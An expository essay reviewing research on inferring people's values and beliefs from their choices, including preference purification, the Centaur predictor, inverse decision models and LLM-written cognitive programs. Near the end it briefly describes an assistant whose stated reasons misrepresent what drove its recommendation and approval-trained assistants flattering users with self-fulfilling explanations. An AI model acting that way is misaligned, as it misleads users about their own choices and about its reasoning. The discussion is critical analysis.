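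Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave 29 people problems of this kind, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and let them choose again. Breaking the rule remained the most common response. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, report that two larger recent studies replicated the result.

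In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students, which of several rules they wanted to follow, without presenting any arguments. If participants accepted a rule, it would determine a choice for them, possibly for real money. Otherwise, they would make the choice themselves. About 85% accepted each of six standard rules. Only about 10% accepted the opposites of these rules, which the researchers included to check that people weren't agreeing to everything. Participants then chose between lotteries that paid up to $30.

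Accepting a rule didn't make people follow it. Those who accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who didn't broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then showed participants each conflict between a rule and their choices. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
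|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an option you didn't choose changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Swapping an outcome both options share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing both options with the same third lottery changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
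| Prefer a lottery with better chances at every level of prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that about half of the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. The 37% of conflicts that participants left unresolved are harder to interpret. Some participants may have been tired, since 31% of first conflicts were left unresolved and 40% of last ones, although this difference too could be chance. Others may not have understood the conflict, since the three rules with the most unresolved conflicts all involve comparing or combining probabilities.

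People may also have changed their choices just because a rule told them to. When participants resolved a conflict, they sided with the rule 79% of the time for the standard rules and 36% for the opposites, so blind obedience doesn't explain most of the effect in the laboratory. But in an online follow-up with 500 people, which tested only the rule about mixing, participants seemed to be deferring to the rule more than discovering that they agreed with it. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite just as often. Those who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often.

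Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, allowing for repeated observations from each person. People corrected their choices significantly more often for the standard rule than for its opposite in only two of the six comparisons, those for the rules about removing an option and preferring A to C. The other four comparisons don't rule out an effect, because some involve very few people. For the rule about choosing the same way each time, for instance, the data contain only seven conflicts with the opposite rule.

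They then tested the rule about removing an option on 451 new participants. On average, people who accepted the rule and then broke it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This is a clear difference, but most violations remained. While 78% of participants accepted the rule, 51% accepted its opposite. At least 29% therefore accepted both, and many of them can't have understood what they were endorsing.

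Herweg and colleagues suspected that including absurd opposites had made the standard rules look better than they were. They left the opposites out and chose lotteries that might give someone a reason to break a rule. In one problem, both options had a 20% chance of paying €30, but L1 had the better chances overall because it had a 62% chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58% for L2. But on one draw in five, someone who had picked L1 would get nothing and see that L2 would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might knowingly pick L2.

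Participants could revise everything, whether or not they had accepted the rule. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up following and accepting the rule, and as intentional if they kept breaking it and didn't accept it. By this standard, nearly 70% of the violations that could be clearly classified were intentional. The researchers could classify about half of the participants. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% intentionally broke at least one.

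The share of violations that people regard as mistakes depends on the rule, the lotteries and how the experimenter presents them, so a helper can't apply a general rate to a new person. It can still show her a particular inconsistency, and it will learn more if it also gives her reasons on both sides and checks that she understands the inconsistency.

### The argument for purifying preferences

Removing errors from choices in order to find what a person really prefers is called *preference purification*. The argument for it has three premises:

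1. People have stable underlying preferences, which don't depend on how someone presents the options.
2. Their choices depart from these preferences because of errors, such as inattention or weak self-control, which an analyst can identify and remove.
3. What remains is coherent enough to rank the options.

If all three are true, a helper should serve the preferences that remain. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, argued that behavioural economists had assumed the first and third without evidence. They said these economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, but have no psychological theory of how the inner agent forms its preferences. Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria customer who picks cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent, and ask what he would pick with perfect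 knowledge, attention and self-control. He might still want cake more when it is more prominent. His reasoning contains no error, so removing errors wouldn't reveal a fixed preference.

There is plenty of evidence that people construct at least some preferences when asked for them. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% chose the cautious programme over a gamble when it was described as one that would "save 200", but only 22% did when it was described as one in which "400 will die". Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between a bet with a likely small win and one with an unlikely large win, and later to put a price on each. Of 173 participants, 127 gave the unlikely win a higher price in every case where they had chosen the likely one. If these people had a stable underlying preference, it isn't obvious that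 either their choices or their prices revealed it.

Constructed preferences aren't always arbitrary. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, the digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay, but nearly everyone still offered more for the better of two wines. An analyst could rely on how people ranked the wines but not on the prices they offered.

Several replies give up part of the argument to save the rest. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ Within*, answered that purification doesn't require an inner rational agent. An economist can correct for ignorance or inattention to judge what would benefit someone, without claiming that the person already held the corrected preference. This saves the method, but the result is partly the economist's judgement, not simply a fact about the person.

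Bernheim and Rangel's definition doesn't need the third premise, because it can leave options unranked. If the patient's choice changes with the wording, neither having the operation nor refusing it is better for him by their standard. If he always picks a surgeon with a 95% survival rate over one with a 90% rate, whatever the wording, then the first surgeon is better for him.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend a version of the second premise in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They favour *resource rationality*, the theory that many apparent errors come from using limited time and mental effort sensibly. Habit, for instance, can save the effort of planning. An analyst who uses the theory knows which errors to expect, and gives more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. The theory ties a person's preferences to how she would act if she were more thoughtful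 and better informed. But if she forms the preference while thinking, more thought may lead to any of several stable answers, depending on what she considers first.

The revision experiments have the same limit. A participant who changes a choice after seeing a conflict may have recovered a preference she already had or formed a new one to resolve the conflict, and the data would look the same either way. The difference may not matter much to a helper if the participant understands the new choice and sticks to it, but it does matter if she would have stuck just as firmly to the opposite choice after a different explanation.

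### When values shape beliefs

Purification also assumes that an analyst can correct a person's beliefs without changing their values. The 2023 essay *Human decision processes are not well factored* argues that a person's values, beliefs and decision procedure don't exist independently of one another. The usual model treats a political supporter who rejects unwelcome data as a rational agent with a bias added, and each newly discovered bias requires another correction. The essay suggests that needing so many corrections is a sign that the model is wrong.

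It gives an everyday example in which the author tells a colleague about a tool he wants to build, and the colleague asks whether it is the best use of his time. He is attached to the idea because it is his, and this affects how he judges the evidence. With time and effort, he can separate the question of whether the tool would be useful from his feelings about it. But the separation is only local, so the result may still conflict with his other beliefs and values. On this view, people sometimes manage to separate their beliefs from their values, but an analyst cannot assume that the two start out separate.

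Psychologists call reasoning that is biased towards a preferred conclusion *motivated reasoning*. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against, and showed them one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and the two sides ended up further apart. Values needn't be the cause, because someone with good reasons to believe in deterrence should suspect a flaw in a study that finds no deterrent effect.

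In *The Fake News Effect*, Michael Thaler (2024) designed an experiment to rule out that explanation. He asked Americans factual questions on political topics, and had each person give an answer she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. She then saw a message saying the truth was higher or lower than her answer, from a source that was either always right or always wrong. Given her beliefs, both kinds of source were equally likely to send that message, so it gave her no evidence about which kind had sent it. Participants nevertheless put more trust in messages that favoured their political party, which shows that their beliefs were affected by what they wanted to be true.

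The commuter's belief $p$ that the train will run may therefore depend on $u$, the value she puts on it. An analyst who inferred her beliefs from tasks with known goals, as Reddy and colleagues did with their video game, could be misled when applying them to a subject she cares about. Showing her the facts might not correct $p$. A reader of the 2023 essay pointed out that people learn most of what they know about distant matters from others, and that accepting information from people they are in conflict with is risky. Distrust of an opponent's data can therefore be partly a sensible belief about the source and partly loyalty to a side.

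### Learning what one values

Facts can also affect values. People sometimes say that they thought they wanted a certain job until they had it. Some writers on AI alignment take this literally and hold that a person has beliefs about her own values, and that feelings such as pleasure, disgust and disappointment are evidence about those values.

Suppose the commuter tries the train for the first time and has a miserable journey. Beforehand, she thought it 50% likely that she disliked trains. If people who dislike trains feel miserable on 90% of first journeys and other people on 10%, she should now be 90% sure that she dislikes them. But suppose she also had a bad cold, and that with a cold the figures are 98% and 80%. She should then be only 55% sure ($0.98/(0.98+0.80) = 0.55$), because the cold would probably have made her miserable even if she didn't dislike trains.

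This view would explain why people can be wrong about what they want, and why a helper should treat even a sincere statement of values as an estimate. It also suggests that the contented woman's evidence is incomplete, because she has never been to school and so has had no feelings about it to learn from.

But she can learn about her values only if there is something for her to be right or wrong about. Someone who loved loud parties at 20 and avoids them at 40 may have discovered a lasting preference for quiet, or her values may have changed. It is also unclear which feelings are evidence of her values and which are noise. Most people would discount misery caused by a cold, but they disagree about pleasure from a drug, or from a simulation that nobody inside could tell from real life. Two people with identical feelings could still disagree about whether such pleasures reflect their values,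 and more feelings of the same kind wouldn't settle it.

### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that many AI researchers are wrong to treat preferences as basic. A preference only ranks one option above another. People usually have reasons for the ranking, which draw on concepts such as honesty, beauty or health. Philosophers call these *thick* concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act made it easier. A model that stores helpfulness as a number in a reward function leaves out the factual reasoning that produced the number, and may be unable to identify what would count as helpful in a new situation.

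Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale. Their example is a person choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure, prosperous one without political freedom. She may prefer neither and yet not regard them as equal. If she did regard them as equal, an extra £100 a year in one country would make her prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. A reward function gives every option a number, so it can't represent this. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have such gaps in their preferences.

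As an alternative, they propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person *evaluates* the options separately by each value that matters to her, *commensurates* the results, where she can, by deciding how to trade them off, and then *decides*. In the migration example, the evaluations would put one country ahead on freedom and the other on security. The second stage might produce no ranking, and a helper could then tell her so instead of inventing a trade-off. But the model has more hidden parts than a reward function, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal them. They suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for the concepts, since these models learn from text how people use the words.

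### What a factored model can still claim

If values and beliefs are only partly entangled, a model that separates them can still work in some cases, and an analyst can test which ones. The commuter is a good candidate, because most people don't value a timetable for its own sake. The commuter in the earlier example who still took the bus on 75% of mornings after learning that the train always ran valued the bus at 4 noise units and the train at $u = 2.9$. Suppose the train company then announces that, for a month, the train will run on only half of mornings, chosen at random. If only her belief has changed, she should now take the bus on 93% of mornings, because the bus's advantage in expected value is $4 - 0.5 \times 2.9 = 2.55$ noise units.

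If she takes the bus on 80% of mornings instead, the same calculation gives $u = 5.2$. Either she didn't believe what she was told about the train, or her noise level has changed, or the train has become more attractive to her now that it is scarce. Asking her how likely she thinks the train is to run would help check the first explanation. If the separation fails even after such checks, the analyst shouldn't use a single value of $u$ to predict what she would do under a third timetable.

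This test is most likely to fail where a belief is part of someone's identity. If the commuter despises the mayor who built the railway, she may respond to good news about its punctuality by doubting the figures or deciding that punctuality was never important. An analyst could add a term for her dislike of the mayor, but would have to decide whether to respect that dislike as one of her values or correct it as a bias.

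A factored model can also be limited to comparisons that stay the same when the options are described differently. For the patient, it could include a preference for the surgeon with the higher survival rate and show that his view of the operation itself changes with the wording. It can use a single number where people routinely trade one thing for another, as the commuter does with minutes and fares. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Choosing between two countries isn't such a task, and a reward function fitted to a migrant's final decision would imply a rate of exchange between freedom and security that she may never have accepted.

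## Models of decisions that people can read and check

A model that separates the commuter's values from her beliefs can still get both wrong, and she is often the person best placed to notice. She needs a *legible* model, one that shows the values, beliefs and errors it attributes to her, so that she can check and dispute them.

A legible model doesn't necessarily predict well, and a model that is legible and predicts well may still be wrong about the causes of a choice. Suppose the commuter takes the bus on 80% of mornings because she thinks the train has only a 30% chance of running. As before, the bus is worth 4 noise units to her, and a train that runs is worth 8.7. Researchers often score a model by its *negative log-likelihood*, its average log loss in predicting her choices, so lower is better. A model that gives each of two options a 50% chance scores 0.69.

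| Model of the commuter | Score on ordinary mornings | Predicted bus share once she knows the train always runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the figure of 80% and nothing else | 0.500 | 80% |
| She is 90% sure the train will run, and it is worth 2.9 to her | 0.500 | 75% |
| She gives the train a 30% chance, and it is worth 8 to her | 0.504 | 2% |

Once she knows the train always runs, she will take the bus on about 1% of mornings. Only the model in the bottom row predicts a figure close to this, but it has the worst score because it slightly underestimates how much she likes the train. The model in the middle row is just as readable and predicts her ordinary mornings as well as any model can, but a helper who relied on it would leave her taking the bus.

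### Predicting choices with Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments in plain English, covering 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, and called the collection Psych-101. Each transcript contains the instructions and one participant's whole session, trial by trial. To build Centaur, they left the language model Llama 3.1 70B unchanged and trained small added components, called adapters, to predict the participants' responses. The adapters amounted to 0.15% of the original model's size.

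The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for Llama without the training and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models such as prospect theory. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the response a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison favours Centaur somewhat, because each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adjust its predictions to each participant using earlier trials in the transcript.

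Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data, including one with a new cover story, one with an extra option and one on logical reasoning. The new cover story was for the *two-step task*, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places, but sometimes to the other, and a second choice there may pay money. People who plan take those odds into account, while people who act from habit repeat whatever last paid. When the researchers had Centaur play the task, feeding its own responses back to it, some simulated players planned, some acted from habit and some mixed the two, as human players do.

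Critics doubt that this amounts to modelling how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's results on the two-step task reflect a resemblance between its outputs and people's, and that the model departs significantly from the constraints in theories of human reinforcement learning. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur proposes no mechanisms. A theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time, but Centaur could learn that pattern if the data contained it. They also point out that the model has about 7,000 parameters for every recorded choice. Most of these stayed fixed during training, but by Binz and colleagues' figures, even the trained ones outnumber the choices by about ten to one.

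Other critics suspected that Centaur was exploiting shortcuts. Xie and Zhu (2025) found that much of its accuracy survived when the transcript contained little more than a participant's past choices, and Liu and Ding (2025) found the same when they removed the instructions. Each study covered only four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran similar tests on 27, using smaller models trained on the same data. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance remained:

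| What the transcript contained | Share of the advantage that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Placeholders such as "some points" instead of what the participant saw and won | −12% |
| Past choices only | −26% |

So these models do depend on what the participant saw and won. The negative figures mean the models did worse than chance, so some of the drop may come from the altered transcripts being strange rather than from the missing information. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conclusion about Centaur itself. In nine studies of how programmers understand code, Centaur matched people's responses more closely than Llama did and relied less on earlier trials.

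Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants' behavior in familiar experiments as well as Oh and Gobet's reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur did. Size still mattered on 18 unfamiliar experiments, where only three of the fourteen models did better than an ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model not trained on Psych-101.

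### What an accurate predictor is good for

Oh and Gobet agree with the critics that models like these explain nothing about how people make choices. They recommend using the models to estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best prediction anyone could make given the randomness in people's responses. A theory that predicts much less accurately than this is missing something systematic, and the choices it gets wrong may help identify what is missing.

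Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing positive or negative ratings from four experts of varying reliability. They first used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices in words. The proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if the products tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula and scored it on a measure that combines poor fit with a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

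The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the formula didn't. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and the second- and third-best like B. Counting ratings gives A 1 point and B 2. A second rule weights the experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which gives A 1 point and B 0.75. The original formula always picks B here. The researchers replaced it with a weighted average of the two rules, which favours A if the second rule gets more than 80% of the weight. This model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read it. Because they revised and scored it on the same participants' choices, it still needs testing on new people.

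The researchers came up with the readable formula themselves and used Centaur only to find out where to look. Centaur has no variable for what a person believes. Given the commuter's record, such a model might correctly predict that she takes the bus 80% of the time. Someone could add to the transcript that she has learned the train always runs, and see whether the prediction changes. But the right prediction depends on why she took the bus before, which her record of ordinary mornings doesn't show. The model would have to rely on how other people in its training data had reacted to news.

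### Writing down the parameters in advance

A more direct way to make a model readable is to describe a person with a few parameters whose meanings the analyst chooses beforehand. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) set out a general framework for this in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. They noted that most earlier methods assumed a nearly ideal decision-maker and inferred only a utility function, mainly as a step towards copying the behaviour. They wanted instead to understand imperfect behaviour, including biased beliefs.

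In this framework, a planner $F$ turns a problem $\psi$ and a set of parameters $\theta$ into behaviour, $\phi = F(\psi,\theta)$. The parameters can include what the person values, how far ahead they look and what they believe about the world. An inverse planner infers the parameters from the observed behaviour. The analyst has to declare which parameters she imposes as a standard and which she learns from the data. She can then run the planner with the inferred parameters to get the closest behaviour that the chosen parameters can describe, and compare it with what the person did.

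The planner has two parts. One turns observations into beliefs, and the other turns beliefs into actions. A person can therefore act sensibly on a badly updated belief, or badly on an accurate one. In their main example, a boundedly rational person maximises, in simplified notation,

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \lambda_1 D_{\text{actions}} - \lambda_2 D_{\text{world}} - \lambda_3 D_{\text{updates}}.$$

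The three $D$ terms measure how far she departs from a default way of acting, a default view of how the world works and a default way of updating her beliefs. Each $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the corresponding default. Someone with a high $\lambda_1$ acts mostly from habit, and someone with a high $\lambda_3$ hardly changes her mind when she sees new evidence.

The commuter shows what such parameters offer and what they leave open. If only her actions have a default, the model implies

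$$\log\frac{P(\text{bus})}{P(\text{train})} = \log\frac{\text{default bus share}}{\text{default train share}} + \frac{Q(\text{bus})-Q(\text{train})}{\lambda_1}.$$

She takes the bus 80% of the time, so the left side is 1.39. If the analyst imposes an even default, the bus is worth 1.39 units more to her than the train. If the analyst imposes a default of 90% bus, the default contributes 2.20, so the train must be worth 0.81 units more to her and habit explains her bus rides. Both versions are easy to read, and both fit perfectly because her behaviour alone doesn't determine how much of the 1.39 comes from the default and how much from her values. The framework's advantage is that the analyst writes the default down, so she can object to it.

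### Separate slots for beliefs and desires

Neural networks can handle messier data than such formulas, but people usually can't tell what their internal numbers represent. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that must output estimates of what a person wants and believes before it predicts where she is going.

The network was tested on simulated pedestrians with 24 possible destinations, such as classrooms, cafés and gyms, four for each of six kinds of activity. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. On each trip, she picks an activity, picks a place for it that she thinks is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route. The network receives ten of her earlier trips, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It fills a desire slot with a probability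 for each destination and a belief slot with the probability that she thinks each one is open. The last part of the network predicts her destination from only these two slots and a summary of the current route. If she used to visit a café often but hasn't lately, the network can infer that she thinks it has closed.

The researchers trained all the parts together, using the simulator's record of what each pedestrian wanted and believed. Given half of a route, the network ranked the right destination first 36% of the time. In the main test, which used new combinations of false beliefs, it usually beat a network trained the same way that could bypass the slots. A repeat of the comparison with more training runs weakens this result. The network that had to use the slots averaged 20% and the one that could bypass them averaged 25%, although the two were about level when false beliefs were common.

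They then removed each slot in turn and retrained the network. Removing the desire slot made predictions much worse, but removing the belief slot changed accuracy by at most one percentage point and sometimes raised it slightly.

Beliefs had little effect on accuracy because pedestrians thought at most five of the 24 places were closed, and most trips would have ended in the same place without those beliefs. Accuracy is averaged over all trips, so a cause that changes only a few hardly affects it. The same would happen with the commuter if her record covered 200 mornings and she learned just before the last one that the train always runs. A model that wrongly includes a liking for the bus would give her train ride that day a 25% chance, and one that includes her doubts would give it 99%. Averaged over the 200 mornings, the two models' scores would differ by only about 0.007.

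Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether the belief slot contains the pedestrian's beliefs. A developer who checked only the network's predictions could fill the slot with nonsense and hardly notice. Training for accuracy even seems to have made the slot worse. Its score for identifying the places a pedestrian thought were closed, which balances missed closures against false alarms, peaked at 40% early in training, then fell to 33% as the network's learning shifted toward destinations. The slot classified 76% of all places correctly, but marking every place as open would have been correct for 86%.

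Doering and colleagues argue that the belief slot is for predicting what a person would do if she believed something else, so they also tested it by editing its contents. Replacing a pedestrian's desires with those typical of another activity raised the predicted chance of that activity by 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Marking her real destination as closed in the belief slot lowered the predicted chance that she would go there by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, nobody walks to a place she thinks is closed, so the chance should have fallen to zero. The edit moved the prediction in the right direction but by far too little, so this network would badly mispredict what a pedestrian would do if she thought the café was closed.

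Training the network on more examples of false beliefs, with pedestrians who thought up to half of the places were closed, raised its score for identifying closures to about 52%. Records of real people have no labels for beliefs, so Doering and colleagues suggest using events such as an announced service disruption. If a traveller changes her route only after the announcement, the timing is evidence about what she believed before it.

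### Decision models written as programs

Language models can also write a cognitive model as a short program. For the commuter, one might look like this:

```
def chance_of_bus(told_it_runs, p, u):
    belief = 1.0 if told_it_runs else p
    advantage = 4 - belief * u
    return 1 / (1 + exp(-advantage))
```

The second line assumes that she fully believes any announcement about the train. She could point to that line and say that the railway has misled her before.

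GeCCo, a method that Rmus and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to propose programs like this. A computer fits each program to people's choices, and the language model tries to improve on the best so far. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested whether GeCCo finds better programs when it is also given people's spoken reasoning. Their data came from 72 people who reasoned aloud while making 19 choices between risky options. For each person, they ran the search once with the choices alone and once with the choices and a transcript of the reasoning, then scored the programs on ten choices that the language model hadn't been given.

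The transcripts improved the score for 43 of the 72 people, and the average improvement was statistically significant. The researchers also sorted the programs into three main families: those that work out a value for each option before comparing them, those that calculate the difference between the options directly, and those that apply if-then rules. For 50 people, the best program with the transcript belonged to a different family from the best one without it.

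Some of these changes may matter less than they seem. With two options, the softmax rule depends only on the difference between their values, so a program that values each option and one that calculates the difference can make identical predictions. Xie and colleagues say that the changes go beyond the wording of the code, but they don't report how often two searches using the choices alone end in different families, which would show how much of the 69% is due to chance. The better predictions are stronger evidence than these changes that the transcripts contain information the choices don't.

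The commuter's spoken reasoning could supply the missing information. If she says "no point going to the station on a Tuesday", she reveals a belief that her choices on many ordinary mornings would not. But people can be wrong about their own reasoning and may leave out habits they don't notice.

A readable program can also be invalid because it uses the choice it is supposed to predict or anything that happened later. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a method called DisCo, whose Validator rejects such programs, as well as programs that give different answers to the same input. Its Cleaner looks for parameters that are redundant because they rise and fall together or hardly differ between people, and asks the language model to simplify the program.

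DisCo's programs matched or beat standard models in tests of planning, learning and memory. In the planning test, its average score was 221, compared with 255 for the better standard model (lower is better). When the researchers switched off both checks in searches that began from a simple habit model, the average improved to 158. A developer who looked only at the scores would have preferred those searches, but 17.8% of the programs they accepted gave inconsistent answers, and 2.5% used the choice they were meant to predict.

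The learning test shows how two readable programs can explain the same people's choices differently. Participants chose repeatedly among three options, and the best option changed every 15 trials. In the standard model, people differ in how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. In DisCo's program, which has a single learning rate, they differ in how quickly they forget the options they haven't chosen lately. DisCo's program therefore predicts that the longer people have ignored an option, the slower they will be to pick it when it becomes the best. A new experiment could test this by varying how long people ignore an option before it becomes the best.

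If the commuter's record contained only ordinary mornings, her choices would depend on $p$ and $u$ only through their product, 2.61, so the two parameters would look redundant. The Cleaner would then replace them with a single number. This would simplify the program without changing its predictions, but it would also remove the distinction between her belief and her values. A helper who needs that distinction should collect data that can separate the two before simplifying the program.

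### Testing the label "belief"

In the commuter's program, the number $p$ acts as a belief because one line replaces it when she hears that the train is running. Without that line, $p$ could just as well be the share of mornings on which she feels like taking a train, even if it were labelled "belief". An analyst can test the label by checking whether the method recovers known beliefs, whether it predicts what will change when the person gets new information, and whether the person recognises the description.

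**Recovering known parameters.** The analyst simulates commuters with chosen values of $p$ and $u$, fits the model to their choices and compares the estimates with the true values. With only ordinary mornings, the method can't recover $p$, and the analyst discovers this before applying it to real people. Adding ten mornings after each commuter learns that the train always runs would usually distinguish a commuter who had doubted the train from one who doesn't much like it. The estimates would still be rough, because the doubting commuter has a 91% chance of taking no bus on those ten mornings. In that case, the best-fitting $u$ is infinite and the best-fitting $p$ is zero, which would show that she had doubted the train but not how much.

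The analyst should also simulate people who don't fit the model. One example is the commuter who knows the timetable and prefers the train by 0.81 units but has a strong habit of taking the bus. If the news about the train doesn't affect her, the fitted belief model will imply that she was always sure it ran and prefers the bus by 1.39 units. This happens because the model has no parameter for habit, so her habit is counted as a value. Simulations can reveal such mistakes only if the analyst thinks to include their causes. Successful recovery also shows only that the method would work for people like the simulated ones.

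**Forecasting the effect of information.** A real person has to supply the rest of the evidence. Before telling the commuter anything, the analyst writes down what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Ordinary mornings | After a reminder to think before leaving | After she learns the train always runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't much like the train | 80% bus | 80% | 75% |
| She doubts the train will run | 80% bus | 80% | 1% |
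| She takes the bus out of habit | 80% bus | 31% | 80%, or 31% if the news makes her stop and think |

The 31% figure depends on the assumption that a reminder completely removes the effect of habit. The analyst should give the reminder before the news about the train, because the news may also act as a reminder. If she changes her route after a reminder that contains no news, the analyst should suspect habit. If she changes only after hearing about the timetable, a false belief is more likely.

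This check is stricter than predicting more ordinary mornings, because the explanations imply different results. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an AI model used to explain human thinking can fit the data well overall and still fail on the comparisons that an experiment was designed to make. The pedestrian network's belief slot largely failed such a check, because marking a destination as closed barely changed the prediction.

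**Asking the person.** The commuter can often say whether she thought the train would run. If the analyst shows her only one explanation, her agreement is weaker evidence, since people may accept any explanation that sounds reasonable. It is better to ask for her own account first, then show her all three explanations without revealing which one the model ranks highest. If she mentions the timetable in her own account and then picks the false belief, her answers support that label. They don't show that she would endorse the values in the description.

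Disputes are useful if they can change the model. Suppose the model displays $p = 0.3$ and she replies that she was 90% sure the train would run. Using her figure lowers $u$ from 8.7 to 2.9, because the product of $p$ and $u$ has to stay at 2.61. The predicted chance that she takes the bus on informed mornings then rises from 1% to 75%. If she then takes the train every day, her behaviour conflicts with her report. She may have misremembered what she believed, or the announcement may have affected her in some other way. The analyst should show her the conflict and ask again.

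Her account is less reliable on habits and biases, which people may not notice in themselves. If she denies acting from habit but changes her route after every reminder, her behaviour is better evidence than her denial. Researchers have done little to test this kind of checking. The think-aloud study came close, but it evaluated the programs by how well they predicted choices, without asking participants whether the programs described them accurately.

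### Readable explanations that mislead

People can find an explanation convincing because it is simple, even when it is wrong. Suppose a commuter would prefer the train but takes the bus because she underestimates how often the train runs. The explanation "You prefer the bus" is simpler than the true one and matches what she sees herself doing, so she might well agree with it. If she has never checked the timetable, she has no way of knowing that her choice depends on a mistake.

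Shah, Warstadt and colleagues review evidence that the reasoning a language model writes out can misrepresent what determined its answer. The model may justify an answer it had already reached, or leave out the real reason. An assistant could tell the commuter that it recommends the bus because she likes to read on the way, when the recommendation depends on how often she has taken the bus before. She could test this by telling the assistant that she has stopped reading on the bus. If the recommendation and the assistant's confidence in it stay the same, the stated reason probably had little effect.

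An explanation can be self-fulfilling. If an assistant tells the commuter that she is a bus person, she may stop considering the train and take the bus on 95% of mornings. Her choices would then seem to confirm what the assistant told her. To guard against this, the assistant could record its forecast before showing her the explanation, and compare her with similar commuters who haven't seen one. The risk is greater if developers train the assistant on users' approval, because people may prefer being told that they have settled tastes to being told that they misread a timetable.

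It also matters who can read the explanation. Doering and colleagues warn that companies or governments could use models of people's beliefs and desires to predict dissent or ill health from those people's movements, without their knowledge. A transport company that knew the commuter doubted the train could send her a timetable, but a company that ran only buses could use the same model to keep her doubting the train.
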